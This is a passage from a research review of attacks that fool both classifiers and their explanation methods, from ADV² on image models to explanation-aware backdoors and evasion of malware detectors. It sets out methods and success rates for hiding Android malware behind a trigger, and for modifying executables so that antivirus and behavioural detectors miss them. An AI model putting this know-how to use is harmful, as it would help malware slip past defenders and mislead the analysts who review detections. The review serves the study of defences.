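
| Explainer | Verdict changed by ADV² | Map distance after PGD | Map distance after ADV² |
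|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 100%, 100% | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| CAM | 100%, 100% | 0.22, 0.31 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| MASK | 98%, 96% | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.09, 0.09 |
| RTS | 100%, 100% | 0.22, 0.26 | 0.01, 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the joint attack's maps were over 60% closer to the originals than PGD's for every explainer. The rounded figures are well above 60% for CAM, MASK and RTS, but for GRAD they are 60% on ResNet and 55% on DenseNet.

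They also measured overlap, which is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that either one highlights. ADV² scored above 0.5 with all four explainers and above 0.9 with RTS. With MASK on ResNet, it scored 0.65, compared with 0.21 for PGD. They counted a map as plausible if its overlap exceeded 0.5, a rule from object detection for deciding whether a predicted box has found its object. Nobody tested whether people would accept a map with that score. The claim that viewers couldn't tell the maps apart is based on example pictures and these measures.

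GRAD had the lowest overlap scores, so it may be the most robust of the four. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the attack has to use the gradient to change the verdict while trying to leave the gradient unchanged. The distances make the ranking less clear. GRAD's maps were closer to the originals than MASK's were, and ADV² improved less on PGD with GRAD partly because PGD hadn't changed GRAD's maps much.

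The attack also worked on a competition-winning classifier for skin lesions, with overlaps above 0.62 for all four explainers. Another version of ADV² moves pixels instead of changing their brightness, and it also kept the maps much closer to the originals than its plain counterpart did. MASK resisted that version better than the other explainers did, so an explainer's robustness seems to depend on the attack.

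### Maps chosen at random

The original map might be easy to keep because the altered image is still almost the same as the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore also chose target maps unrelated to the image. In one test, the target was a rectangle or circle at a random angle and position, with everything inside marked as important and everything outside as unimportant. The verdict changed on 99% of images with MASK and on all images with the other explainers.

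The attack also moved the maps towards the random target shape, but matched it more closely with CAM than with GRAD. With CAM, the attacked maps were on average 0.04 from the target and 0.50 from the images' original maps. With GRAD, they were 0.10 from the target and 0.16 from the originals, so the attack reproduced the shape poorly.

In the other test, the target was the map of a real image from a different class. The attacker might make the classifier assign a picture to one class while the explainer produced a map belonging to another. The attack achieved the intended verdict for every image and explainer, and the maps were very similar to their targets.

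Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a gap between prediction and interpretation, meaning that an explainer describes only part of what the classifier does. An attacker can use the rest to change the verdict. The tests show that the verdict and the map can change independently. They are weaker evidence that the explainer is at fault, because when the classifier's score is sharply curved, two nearly identical images can have very different maps even if the explainer is accurate.

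The second test also left out the combination a malware author would want, a benign verdict with a goodware map. Zhang and colleagues never took the target map from the target class, because they wanted to show a mismatch. The malware author's combination is probably easier to achieve, since the verdict and the map agree, but ADV² gives no figures for it.

### Transfer from one explainer to another

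If each explainer captures only one aspect of the classifier, an image made to fool one explainer should often fail to fool the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ResNet. In the table below, the rows list the explainer that produced the map, and the columns list the explainer the attack targeted. The numbers are again distances from the original map.

| Map drawn by | Aimed at GRAD | Aimed at CAM | Aimed at MASK | Aimed at RTS | PGD |
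|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

In every row, images made for a different explainer gave at least twice the distance of images made for the explainer that produced the map. In five of the twelve pairings, the joint attack did worse than PGD, which ignores explanations. The worst result came from images made for MASK and explained by RTS, where the distance was 0.74, compared with 0.22 for PGD.

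Some transfer did occur. Images made for CAM gave smaller distances than PGD's with all three other explainers, most clearly with RTS (0.13 against 0.22). These attacks show that an attacker who guesses the wrong explainer gains little. But each attack targeted only one explainer, so the results don't show how hard it would be to fool several at once, which is what matters for defences that combine explainers.

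### Feature squeezing

Zhang and colleagues then used feature squeezing to check whether the joint attack is easier to detect than PGD by other means. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels or blurring it slightly, and compares the classifier's answers before and after. A large disagreement suggests an attack, because simplifying an image often disrupts adversarial changes. The table shows the share of attack images that the method caught on ResNet. In the adaptive versions, the attacker knows about the squeezing and adds a term that keeps the answer stable under it.

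| Simplification | PGD | Joint, MASK | Joint, RTS | Adaptive, MASK | Adaptive, RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness cut to 2 bits | 92.3% | 84.1% | 94.0% | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| Brightness cut to 3 bits | 72.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% | 35.9% | 13.9% |
| Local smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 51.7% | 29.4% |

They judged that the overall detection rates for PGD and the basic joint attack did not differ significantly. That seems generous to the joint attack, which was detected at a higher rate than PGD in seven of the eight comparisons. Non-local smoothing caught about three quarters of the joint images and about half of PGD's. Adding the explanation goal appears to have made the images more fragile.

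The adaptive attack removed most of this protection and barely reduced the overlap between the maps, which fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with MASK and stayed at about 0.93 with RTS. But the experiments included no adaptive version of PGD, so it's unknown whether the joint attack would still be easier to catch if both attacks were adapted to the detector.

### What the second goal cost

These results appear to contradict the idea that a joint attack is harder than plain evasion. Adding the second goal reduced the success rate by at most four percentage points and made no difference in six of the eight combinations of network and explainer. Joint solutions were evidently common enough that a good search almost always found one.

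However, the success rate is only a rough measure of how much harder the joint attack is than the plain one. It counts only the verdict, and Zhang and colleagues report the map results as averages, so we can't tell how many images met both goals at once. PGD, the plain attack, already succeeds 100% of the time, so the rate can't show how much easier it might be. A tighter cap on pixel changes could have revealed a difference. Both attacks were limited to 1,000 steps in the comparison, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many each needed, and each joint step takes extra computation.

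The conditions also strongly favoured the attacker. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the attacker can change each one slightly, so there are many ways to adjust the map without undoing the change of verdict. With full access to the model, the attacker can work out whether to raise or lower each number. Unlike a program, an image also does not have to keep working after it is changed.

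The choice of explainers also mattered. Zhang and colleagues found a conflict between the two goals in their theoretical analysis of integrated gradients, but their experiments didn't include that method or SHAP. The lower bound on map distance doesn't apply to GRAD, MASK and RTS, because they don't satisfy completeness. CAM nearly satisfies it, because its map adds up to roughly the class's raw score. But CAM explains whichever class the network predicts, and the new class's score after the attack can equal the old class's score before it, which makes the bound zero.

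### Later attacks on image models

Later work mostly removed the need for full access. For example, *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes a black-box method that first makes attack images on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker can inspect, and then refines them by querying the target for scores. *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) reports success rates above 95% and map similarity above 80%.

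An attacker without access to the model may be unable to check its explanation. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023) describes a test on an app that shows a verdict but no explanation. The attack fooled the app about 30% of the time in one setting and 50% in another. The similarity of the explanation maps was measured on stand-in models, so whether the attack also produced similar maps on the app itself is a guess.

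*Breaking the Illusion of Security via Interpretation* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2025) extended the joint attack to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with a Transformer. Its attack, AdViT, keeps the original explanation map, as ADV² does, but accepts any wrong class. With white-box access, AdViT changed every verdict.

Their comparison with older attacks shows that targeting the explanation as well as the verdict can leave the classifier less confident in the wrong class, which the original ADV² tests could not show. With an explainer called IA-RED2, the average probability given to the wrong class was between 0.17 and 0.40 under ADV², depending on the model, and between 0.55 and 0.60 under PGD. With the other explainer, the two attacks were about equal. The gap may partly reflect a short search, since the listed settings allow only 20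 steps, compared with hundreds in the original study. AdViT usually beat both, but it also pushes against the correct answer at every stage of the network, so its lead doesn't show that attacking the explanation makes it easier to change the verdict.

In the black-box version, AdViT makes five attack images on a surrogate, then repeatedly combines and mutates them until the target's verdict changes. Abdukhamidov and colleagues report success rates of 82% to 100% in their detailed results, with an average of 120 to 197 queries, although their abstract claims 100% success. Images made on one surrogate fooled a particular target 40% of the time without queries and 100% of the time with them. The Square attack, a plain attack that uses only queries, succeeded 87% to 89% of the time and needed over 400 queries. Square had no surrogate to start from, so this doesn't mean that the joint attack is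 easier.

The search scores candidates only on the verdict and the size of the change, not on the target's map. The overlap of about 0.80 with the original maps carries over from the surrogate, where the attacker used the same type of explainer as the target. An attacker can thus fool an explainer without seeing its output, but this might fail if the defender used a different type, since ADV² transferred poorly between explainers. AdViT also fooled four deployed models from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and DeepMind 73% to 100% of the time, but those results cover only the verdict.

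An attacker who can see the explanation maps can manipulate them directly. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) presents a black-box method that makes an image's map match any target, using only the maps and the classifier's output probabilities. *eXIAA* also needs no access to the model's internals, and it builds its changes from the explanation of an image in the runner-up class. Both methods attack only the explanation, which is easier than changing the verdict as well.

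*Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) describes a different kind of joint attack on vision transformers, called A-SAGE, which moves the explanation map away from the original instead of preserving it. It lowers the importance of the patches that supported the correct answer, raises that of the background, and spreads out the network's attention. The cap on pixel changes was about twice that of ADV². Images made on one transformer fooled another, ViT-B, 79.4% of the time and the convolutional ResNet-50 49.7% of the time, without any queries to either model.

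Here the explanation terms improved the success rate. On transformers, the average rate was 76% with the classification loss alone and 83% with both explanation terms, or about 81% if the surrogate itself is excluded. On convolutional networks, the rate rose from 31% to 40%. This doesn't conflict with the rule that the joint attack is never easier, because the rule compares the best possible attacks, and an extra term can help an imperfect search find changes that work on models other than the surrogate. Also, these rates count an attack as successful if it changes the verdict, whatever happens to the explanation.

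The evidence that the new maps are convincing is much weaker. Zheng and colleagues found almost no similarity between the maps before and after the attack, but a meaningless map could give the same result. They rely on examples to show that the new maps are plausible. In one, a classifier mislabels an espresso as eggnog and its map highlights the froth. In another, a second classifier mislabels the same picture and its map shifts to the background.

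Even so, A-SAGE suggests why controlling the explanation as well as the verdict is harder in some attacks than in others. ADV² has to keep evidence for the old class in the map while making the classifier choose a new one, so its two goals conflict. A-SAGE removes that evidence from the map, which can also help to change the verdict. A malware author who wants a goodware map is closer to A-SAGE's situation, provided the program can work without the features that reveal it as malware.

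## Joint attacks tested on security data

Researchers have tested the joint attack far less often on security data than on images. In an early study, *Black Box Attacks on Explainable Artificial Intelligence(XAI) methods in Cyber Security*, Kuppa and Le-Khac (2020) designed a black-box attack on gradient-based explainers because other work had concentrated on white-box attacks. They tested it on three security datasets and report that it could mislead the classifier and the explainer together, or change the explanation without changing the verdict.

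This is weaker evidence than ADV² provides for images. The abstract gives no success rates, and misleading an explainer is a less specific goal than making an attribution resemble that of goodware, because an attribution can be wrong in many ways. The data were also tabular (rows of numbers), so an altered row that changes the verdict and misleads the explainer may not correspond to any working file.

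To steer an explanation without seeing inside the explainer, an attacker needs feedback from either the explainer's output or a stand-in model. The defender may be providing that feedback. Nadeem and colleagues found that security researchers sometimes design explanations for a model's users or builders but also expose those explanations to adversaries. If a product shows attributions to its customers, a malware author could buy the product and see them.

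Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied how attacks on security classifiers disturb SHAP explanations. They extended earlier work on neural networks to random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Their four datasets covered phishing addresses and network traffic, and three of their five attacks were black-box methods that work on trees. They computed attributions with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, and summarised their drift in a single number, the Explainability Stability Index.

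Drift is only loosely related to the joint attack, because it measures how far an attribution moves, whereas a joint attack depends on where the attribution ends up. If the attribution barely moves, the altered program still looks like malware to anyone who reads the explanation, but an attribution that moves a long way may resemble that of goodware or of neither class. Some drift is also unavoidable even when the explainer works correctly, because TreeSHAP satisfies completeness, so its shares have to change when the score does.

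### Tampering with the detector beforehand

*Explainable but Vulnerable* (Mia and Pritom, 2025) names three tactics against explanations in cybersecurity: fairwashing (making an unfair model look fair), manipulation, and manipulation through a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. Of the three tactics, the backdoor has the most detailed published results on malware.

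Explanations are a problem for ordinary backdoors because they tend to highlight the trigger, which is what the model has learned to rely on. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, therefore trained the backdoor to control the explanation as well. They start with a working model and continue its training on a mixture of clean and triggered inputs, minimising the sum over all of them of

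(1 − λ) × classification loss + λ × distance between the input's attribution and its target attribution

This resembles the objective of a joint attack on a single program, except that the attacker adjusts the model's parameters instead of the program. To hide the tampering in everyday use, the attacker trains the model to give clean inputs their correct labels and the same attributions as the original model did. Triggered inputs get the label and attribution that the attacker wants. The method needs an explainer whose output changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so Noppel and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with smooth approximations during training and restored the ReLUs afterwards.

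Depending on the target, the attack is either a red herring or a full disguise. A full disguise changes the verdict but keeps the original explanation, and Noppel and colleagues consider it useless for malware.

The attacks were developed on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a network that was 91.9% accurate. In one red-herring test, the trigger was a small square in the image and the target explanation highlighted a square. For each of three explainers, the tampered network classified every triggered image as "automobile", the chosen class, and was still 91.6% to 91.8% accurate on clean images. Inverting each image's own explanation was harder. The verdict still changed almost every time, but the plain gradient explainer did not reliably produce the inverted map.

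Full disguise can also defeat a defence that relies on explanations. SentiNet uses an explainer to find the region of an image behind a verdict, then pastes that region onto clean images. If the verdicts on those images change, the region is probably a trigger. Noppel and colleagues trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements to distinguish triggered images from clean ones. Its accuracy was at least 97% with an ordinary backdoor but at most 66.4% with full disguise, where guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy fell because the explainer had highlighted the wrong part of the image.

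They also tried using ordinary PGD to change the verdict and the backdoor to change only the explanation. With PGD alone, the model classified 70.3% of dog pictures as cats. Adding the trigger afterwards reduced this to 65.7%, and computing the PGD changes with the trigger already in place brought it back to 68.3%. Changing the explanation as well lowered the success rate only slightly because the attacker had already tampered with the model. Noppel and colleagues did not pursue this approach, since an attacker who can install such a backdoor can use it to change the verdict too.

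### The malware test

The malware test was one of the main case studies in Noppel and colleagues' preprint, *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). The 2023 published version reports it in an appendix, with the same figures. The test uses the features of Drebin, the Android detector described earlier, but replaces Drebin's linear scoring rule with a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. The data consist of 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious apps. Noppel and colleagues trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, because a real detector has to judge programs newer than its training data.

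The trigger was the ten web addresses that appeared least often in the training data. Drebin uses the addresses in an app as features and never runs the app, so the addresses do not have to exist. For the target explanation, Noppel and colleagues chose the ten most common features of goodware. They set λ to 0.8 after searching over settings, used plain gradients as the explainer, and averaged the results of ten runs.

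| Measure | Original detector | Tampered detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught, no trigger | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| Share of alarms that are correct, no trigger | 65.9% | 57.4% |
| Malware caught, with trigger | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Top ten features shared with the original explanation, no trigger | n/a | 88.3% |
| Top ten features shared with the attacker's list, with trigger | n/a | 99.9% |

With the trigger, the tampered detector missed nearly all the malware, and its explanations listed almost exactly the features the attacker had chosen. For one malicious app, the explanation without the trigger included permission to draw over other apps' windows, a call that reads the phone's location from the mobile network, and a call that runs system commands. With the trigger, it contained ordinary items such as internet access and the entry for the app's start screen. Three features, including permission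 to check the network's state, appeared in both lists.

This joint attack on malware data succeeded about as fully as these measures allow, but the measures are fairly lenient. The overlap counts which features are in the top ten and ignores their order, their signs and everything below tenth place. Noppel and colleagues also chose the target because its features are common among goodware, not because any legitimate app has that attribution. The trigger gives almost every malicious app the same top ten features in its explanation, whereas real goodware is varied, so an analyst who might be convinced by one such explanation should find a dozen identical ones odd.

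Plain gradients also make the attacker's task easier because they measure how the score would respond to a feature whether or not the app has it. An explanation could therefore list a permission that the app never requests, though an analyst who checked the list against the app would notice.

The tampering also leaves traces when the trigger is absent. In Noppel and colleagues' figures, the tampered detector catches more malware than the original, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct. Together, these results imply that it flags about a third more apps and raises about two thirds more false alarms, which contradicts their statement that the new models lean towards benign verdicts. A defender who kept records of the alarm rate might notice the increase. A defender with a trusted copy of the original model could also compare explanations on clean inputs, where more than one in ten of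 the top features had changed. In the preprint, Noppel and colleagues mention another possible sign, that their backdoors change the model's parameters more than ordinary backdoors do.

It is unclear which side effects came from changing the explanation as well as the verdict, because the malware results include no ordinary backdoor on the same detector for comparison. Some of the extra false alarms might come from changing the verdict alone.

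### Why the choice of explainer matters

A small invented detector shows how a backdoor can keep its trigger out of a gradient explanation. Let *A* be a suspicious trait and *D* a harmless one, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The original detector's score is 3*A*, and a positive score means malware. The attacker changes the rule to

score = 3*A*(1 − *s*) − 2*Ds*

where *s* is a switch that depends on the ten trigger addresses. It rises steadily from 0 when the app has none of them to 1 when it has nine, and the tenth makes no difference. A malicious app with both traits and no trigger scores 3, as before. With all ten addresses it scores −2.

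At that point the slope for *A* is 0 because the switch has turned off its term, and the slope for the addresses is 0 because the switch no longer changes. The slope for *D* is −2. A gradient explanation therefore attributes the verdict entirely to the harmless trait *D* and shows neither the suspicious trait nor the trigger.

Integrated gradients instead average the slopes along the path from an empty program to this one, and most of that path lies where the switch is still turning. *A* receives +1.35, *D* receives −1.10 and the ten addresses together receive −2.25. These add up to the score of −2, as completeness requires. The analyst now sees the suspicious trait, and also sees that a group of obscure web addresses receives a large share of the credit.

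The numbers would change if the attacker followed a different rule, and an attacker who expected integrated gradients could put that explainer into the training objective. But the example shows why success against plain gradients doesn't carry over to other explainers. Noppel and colleagues found much the same on images. A backdoor trained against one explainer generally did not fool the others, though it had a mild tendency to transfer between two methods whose maps look alike. They suggest comparing several explainers as a defence, but point out that an attacker could train against several at once, which they left for future work.

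Explainers that only query the model are also vulnerable to tampering. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations*, from intellisec, the research group that released the code for the backdoors, describes an attack on LIME called Makrut. LIME fits its linear model to the detector's probabilities, which can change a good deal without crossing the threshold that decides the verdict. A tampered model can therefore give the expected verdicts while its probabilities produce misleading LIME explanations. One version of Makrut produces a chosen explanation whenever a trigger is present. The attack was not tested on malware, but the same weakness could affect any malware detector that analysts explain with LIME.

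### An attacker who can only submit a file

The backdoor requires much more access than most malware authors have. Noppel and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the training process. They give several examples of who might have this control, including a company that trains models for others and an intruder who replaces the whole model on a victim's system. Attackers can also plant backdoors through data poisoning, which means slipping samples into the training set, but that would not be enough to carry out this attack as published. A poisoner can supply programs and perhaps labels, but the attack also needs an explanation term in the training objective, and the defender chooses that objective.

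The row for malware caught with the trigger shows that the attack depends on this access. When Noppel and colleagues added the ten addresses to malware, the original detector caught 70.2% of it, compared with 70.0% without them. A malware author who can only submit files would therefore gain nothing by copying the trigger.

The backdoor result doesn't show how common joint solutions are for a detector that hasn't been tampered with. An attacker who can only alter the program has to find a version that gets both the desired verdict and the desired explanation from a fixed detector. With a backdoor, the attacker changes the detector until every program with the trigger gets both. The perfect success rate is therefore mainly evidence of what a network with 200 units in each layer can learn, and it provides very little information about how hard the file-only attack is.

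A backdoor takes a lot of work to plant, but only once. Afterwards, anyone who knows the trigger can use it on any number of malicious apps without searching for changes to each one. It stops working if the defender retrains from scratch or replaces the model with a clean copy. The file-only attacker has to find suitable changes for each program, but doesn't need an accomplice inside the company that makes the detector. I would treat the backdoor as a supply-chain security problem. A defender can reduce it by protecting the training process and checking that the deployed model is the one they trained, but those precautions don't stop an attacker who alters only the program.

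### No complete demonstration on an executable

A full demonstration of the joint attack would use a detector that nobody has tampered with. The researchers would alter a malicious program, run the altered file to confirm that it still behaved as before, and show that the detector classified that same file as benign, with an attribution resembling that of goodware.

A search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study. It covered papers and project pages on attacks against explanations in cybersecurity, explanation-aware backdoors, and the use of explainers to evade malware detectors. The search could have missed an obscure paper, and companies or criminals may have done this work without publishing it.

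Each published experiment leaves out a different part of the attack. Noppel and colleagues came closest with malware data, but they tampered with the detector and report no rebuilt apps. They set the trigger in the feature vectors and argued that adding web addresses to an app would not disturb the rest of its code. That is plausible, because text that no instruction uses should have no effect when the program runs, so rebuilding the apps looks like a fairly small step for the backdoor attack. Inert additions are less promising for an attacker who can change only the file, because the malicious features can keep their shares of the attribution. Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack is closer to what an outsider could attempt, since it does not need access to the model's internals, but their evidence comes from tabular data.

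## What attacks on real executables show

No one has fully demonstrated the joint attack on a working program, but researchers have demonstrated several attacks that aim only to change the verdict. These show how much an attacker can alter a file that must still run. What we can infer from them about explanations depends on the kind of change each attack made.

### From the wanted vector back to a program

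An attack in feature space produces a feature vector, and the attacker must then find a program that has that vector. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why this step is hard in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. A function φ maps each program *z* to its feature vector φ(*z*). For most software detectors, φ cannot be inverted, because many different programs can share one vector and some vectors belong to no program.

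The attacker can't simply follow gradients back to the program, because software can only be changed in discrete steps, and many of those changes break it. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of replacing a call that writes a file with one that reads it, which changes what the program does. A wrong byte in an instruction can crash the program. A single edit also tends to change several features at once.

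The many-to-one mapping could in principle help the attacker. A malicious program with the same vector as a goodware program would get the same score and attribution, which would be a perfect joint attack. But an attacker can't tell from the vector alone how to write such a program, or whether one exists that still does the damage.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on altering a program. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically, and often can add content but not remove it. The altered program must behave as it did before, which researchers check with tests because no general procedure can prove it. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, such as a step that removes code that never runs.

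Each constraint also affects the explanation. As in the worked example, an attacker who can only add content leaves the original evidence in the file, and any feature the malware needs to work also stays. Plausibility becomes harder to achieve because an attribution shows the person inspecting the program where to look. If preprocessing removes the added content, the original verdict and explanation both return.

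Two theorems by Pierazzi and colleagues describe when a feature-space attack carries over to programs. If no permitted feature vector evades the detector, no program does. If one does evade it, and the attacker can build a valid program that has exactly the features of any permitted vector, then a working evasive program exists. Programs rarely give the attacker that much control, whereas images do because each pixel can be set separately.

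The same reasoning applies to the joint attack, because the explainer reads the same vector as the detector. If no permitted vector combines a benign score with a goodware-like attribution, nobody can build a program that does. Pierazzi and colleagues also suggest that attackers can limit their search to the features they can change freely. This makes sense for plain evasion but is less useful for a joint attack, because those features are mostly ones an attacker can add, while the incriminating shares of the attribution belong to features the attacker can't freely change.

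### Side effects and conspicuous additions

When an attacker aims for a change δ in the vector, the altered program *z*′ usually ends up somewhere else:

φ(*z*′) = φ(*z*) + δ + η

The extra term η contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, which change only because the program has to satisfy the constraints. For example, a new call to a system function needs valid parameters and the libraries it depends on, and each of these may count as a feature. Attackers generally can't compute η in advance, and the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

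Side effects need not move the vector in the direction the attacker chose, so they can raise or lower the score. If the attacker has already found the lowest-scoring permitted vector, being limited to vectors that real programs have can't lower the score further.

In plain evasion, only the total effect on the score matters. Suppose an attacker adds something to a program to lower a linear detector's score by 2, and the addition has side effects that contribute +1 and −1 through two other features. These contributions cancel, so the score still falls by 2, but both appear in the attribution map. If the goodware program that the attacker wants to imitate has neither feature, they add 2 to the L1 distance between the two programs' maps. A joint attack would therefore have to remove both side effects.

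An explanation can also give the added content conspicuous credit. Because MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response, content appended after a file's existing bytes can raise that maximum but can't lower it. In a simplified version that multiplies each maximum by a fixed weight and adds up the results, the appended content can't weaken a filter that signals malware, so it can lower the score only by strengthening filters that signal goodware.

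Suppose the original bytes trigger only malware filters, for a score of 6, and the appended content lowers the score to −1. An accurate attribution would give the appended block −7 and still show +6 on the original bytes. A goodware file could also score −1, but an analyst would probably find it odd that a single block outweighs so much evidence of malware. The real network has another layer between the maxima and the score, so the actual attributions might differ somewhat from these numbers. Some defenders also build detectors that resist added content altogether.

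### Evasion by programs that still run

Pierazzi and colleagues counted over 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years. Roughly 40 focused on malware, and many of those worked only in feature space, changing feature values without producing a modified file. Studies that alter files and check that the files still work are more informative.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tested the file scanners of 11 antivirus products, ten of them commercial. The scanners returned only a verdict for each query. Yang and colleagues masked parts of known malware to see when the verdict changed, and found that the verdict depended on fewer than 20 critical places in about 93% of the files. They then trained a stand-in model for each product, using a dataset of 241,070 programs. On average, the stand-ins gave the same verdict as the products on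 97.43% of test files and located 85.07% of the critical places.

When changes targeted the regions that the stand-ins identified, the files evaded the products 83.78% of the time on average, and at least 75% of the time for every product. Two generic evasion methods, which used only the stand-ins' verdicts, succeeded 9.43% and 20.87% of the time. The targeted changes amounted to about 3% of a file's size, compared with about 345% and 11% for the generic methods.

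Yang and colleagues separately checked whether 48 programs still worked after the targeted changes, and 44 did. The main evasion rate therefore includes some files that no longer run. If files that evade are as likely to break as files that don't, about 77% of the attempts produced working malware that the scanner missed. The test covered only scans of files up to one megabyte and did not include the products' monitoring of running programs.

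The study didn't measure explanations after evasion, and the products supplied none. Many of the products' alarms seem to come from matching a specific pattern, which is then the obvious explanation for the alarm. As a check, Yang and colleagues copied the predicted regions into goodware, which caused false alarms in nine of the 11 products, at an average rate of about 81%.

When a change breaks the pattern a scanner matches, the alarm and its explanation disappear together. Such a scanner has no score to divide up after a benign verdict, so evasion alone achieves nearly everything wanted by an attacker who targets both the verdict and the explanation. That changes if the defender also runs a scoring detector on the file, because most of the 3% was supporting content added elsewhere in the program, and that content might receive a visible share of the score.

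In *Tarallo*, Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) attacked two behavioural detectors, neural networks that read the sequence of calls a program makes to Windows functions while it runs in a sandbox, an isolated test machine. The same malware can make different calls from one run to the next, so the file alone doesn't determine its feature vector, and a change that works on one recording may fail on another. The researchers therefore recorded each program several times and planned the attack around either the longest recording or several recordings at once. The attack only added calls, since removing any could break the malware.

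When it altered only the recorded sequences, the attack succeeded 97% to 99% of the time, adding about 30 calls on average. A stricter test changed the files, ran them again and counted the runs that the detector classified as benign. With white-box access, 57% to 99% of runs were classified that way. The 99% result comes from 73 runs with a tight limit on added calls and programs that offered only a few kinds of call to add. Under the loosest limits, with over 1,400 runs for each way of planning the attack, the results were 57% and 65%.

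In the black-box test, the attackers planned their changes on one detector and tried them on the other, which 47% to 63% of runs evaded. The second detector had failed to recognise the original malware at its recommended threshold, so Digregorio and colleagues lowered the threshold until it caught over 95%. At that setting it also flagged 10% to 33% of goodware, so these evasion rates are a poor guide to how a detector set up for everyday use would perform. The malware kept its behaviour in 89% of cases. Digregorio and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because some of the differences in behaviour may be ordinary variation between runs.

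Digregorio and colleagues did not measure the explanation after evasion. The suspicious calls might keep their shares of the attribution, because the attack leaves all the original calls in place. But these networks read each call in context, and the attack chose where to add calls because the same call can matter much more in one place than in another. An added call might therefore shrink the shares of its neighbours, which can't happen in a linear detector. Comparing attributions from before and after the attack would show whether it does.

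The Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues is older, but it suggests more clearly what an analyst would see. They transplanted pieces of code from benign apps into malware, along with whatever each piece needed to work. They attacked Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, they report evading both detectors and generating thousands of altered apps, each in a few minutes.

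The attack's objective has no explanation term, but Drebin is linear, so its attribution is easy to predict. The transplanted code adds features found in real goodware, with their benign shares, and should look more convincing than meaningless filler. Every suspicious feature of the original app keeps exactly the share it had. Against Sec-SVM, the attacker has to change more features, which would add more benign shares to the explanation without removing any malicious ones.

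### Explanations as a guide to the changes

The success rates of explanation-guided evasion are evidence about both the detector and how much an attacker gains from being able to explain the detector's decisions.

In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) attacked a detector based on RoBERTa, a Transformer originally trained on text. The detector converts a graph of which functions call which into a sequence of function names and reads 16 of them. With white-box access, the researchers used integrated gradients to find every function that counted towards a malware verdict and replaced each one with an invented external function. If the verdict stayed the same, they computed new attributions and tried again, for up to five rounds.

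Wheeler and colleagues trained a detector on four fifths of each of two datasets, one of 9,579 programs and one of 148,277. Each trial used 2,500 malicious samples. The mean success rate was 88% to 91% with the smaller dataset, depending on the number of rounds allowed, and 62% to 70% with the larger one. The conclusion gives 94% for the larger dataset, which appears to leave out the samples that the attack couldn't work on because no function had a positive share.

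Those samples made up between 24% and 31% of the total on the larger dataset, which is surprising for an explainer that satisfies completeness. If no share is positive, the reference input must score at least as high for malware as the program does. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that positive shares for parts of a name were lost when they added the parts together, but adding shares doesn't change their total. A badly chosen reference input seems a more likely cause, though numerical error could also contribute.

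Wheeler and colleagues changed only the sequence of names and didn't rebuild any programs. They suggest that an attacker could move the affected functions into a separate library, but acknowledge that moving many of them might break the program. Calls made inside a moved function would also disappear from the graph, and other calls would take their places among the 16 that the detector reads, so the real program's vector could differ from the one they tested. Moving code can't account for every replacement, since several of the most common functions in their data were already external Windows functions.

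Wheeler and colleagues don't report the attributions of samples that evaded detection. Their method still comes closer to a joint attack than most plain evasion does, because it removes the features with malicious attributions. Its weakness is that it replaces them with invented functions that no goodware calls, so an analyst who saw one credited for a benign verdict would have good reason to investigate.

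Earlier work used attributions to decide where in a file to make changes. In 2024, Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, in *Explainability Guided Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Malware Detectors*, computed SHAP values for each byte that MalConv reads. They divided the larger sections of each file into 4,096-byte blocks and tried the same kind of change in the first block, the block with the smallest total absolute SHAP value, and the block with the largest. The table gives the evasion rates.

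| Section of the file | Block with smallest shares | First block | Block with largest shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 17.65% | 27.45% | 57.35% |
| Data | 10.16% | 31.25% | 35.94% |
| Read-only data | 12.24% | 38.78% | 48.98% |
| Resources | 18.78% | 23.14% | 37.99% |

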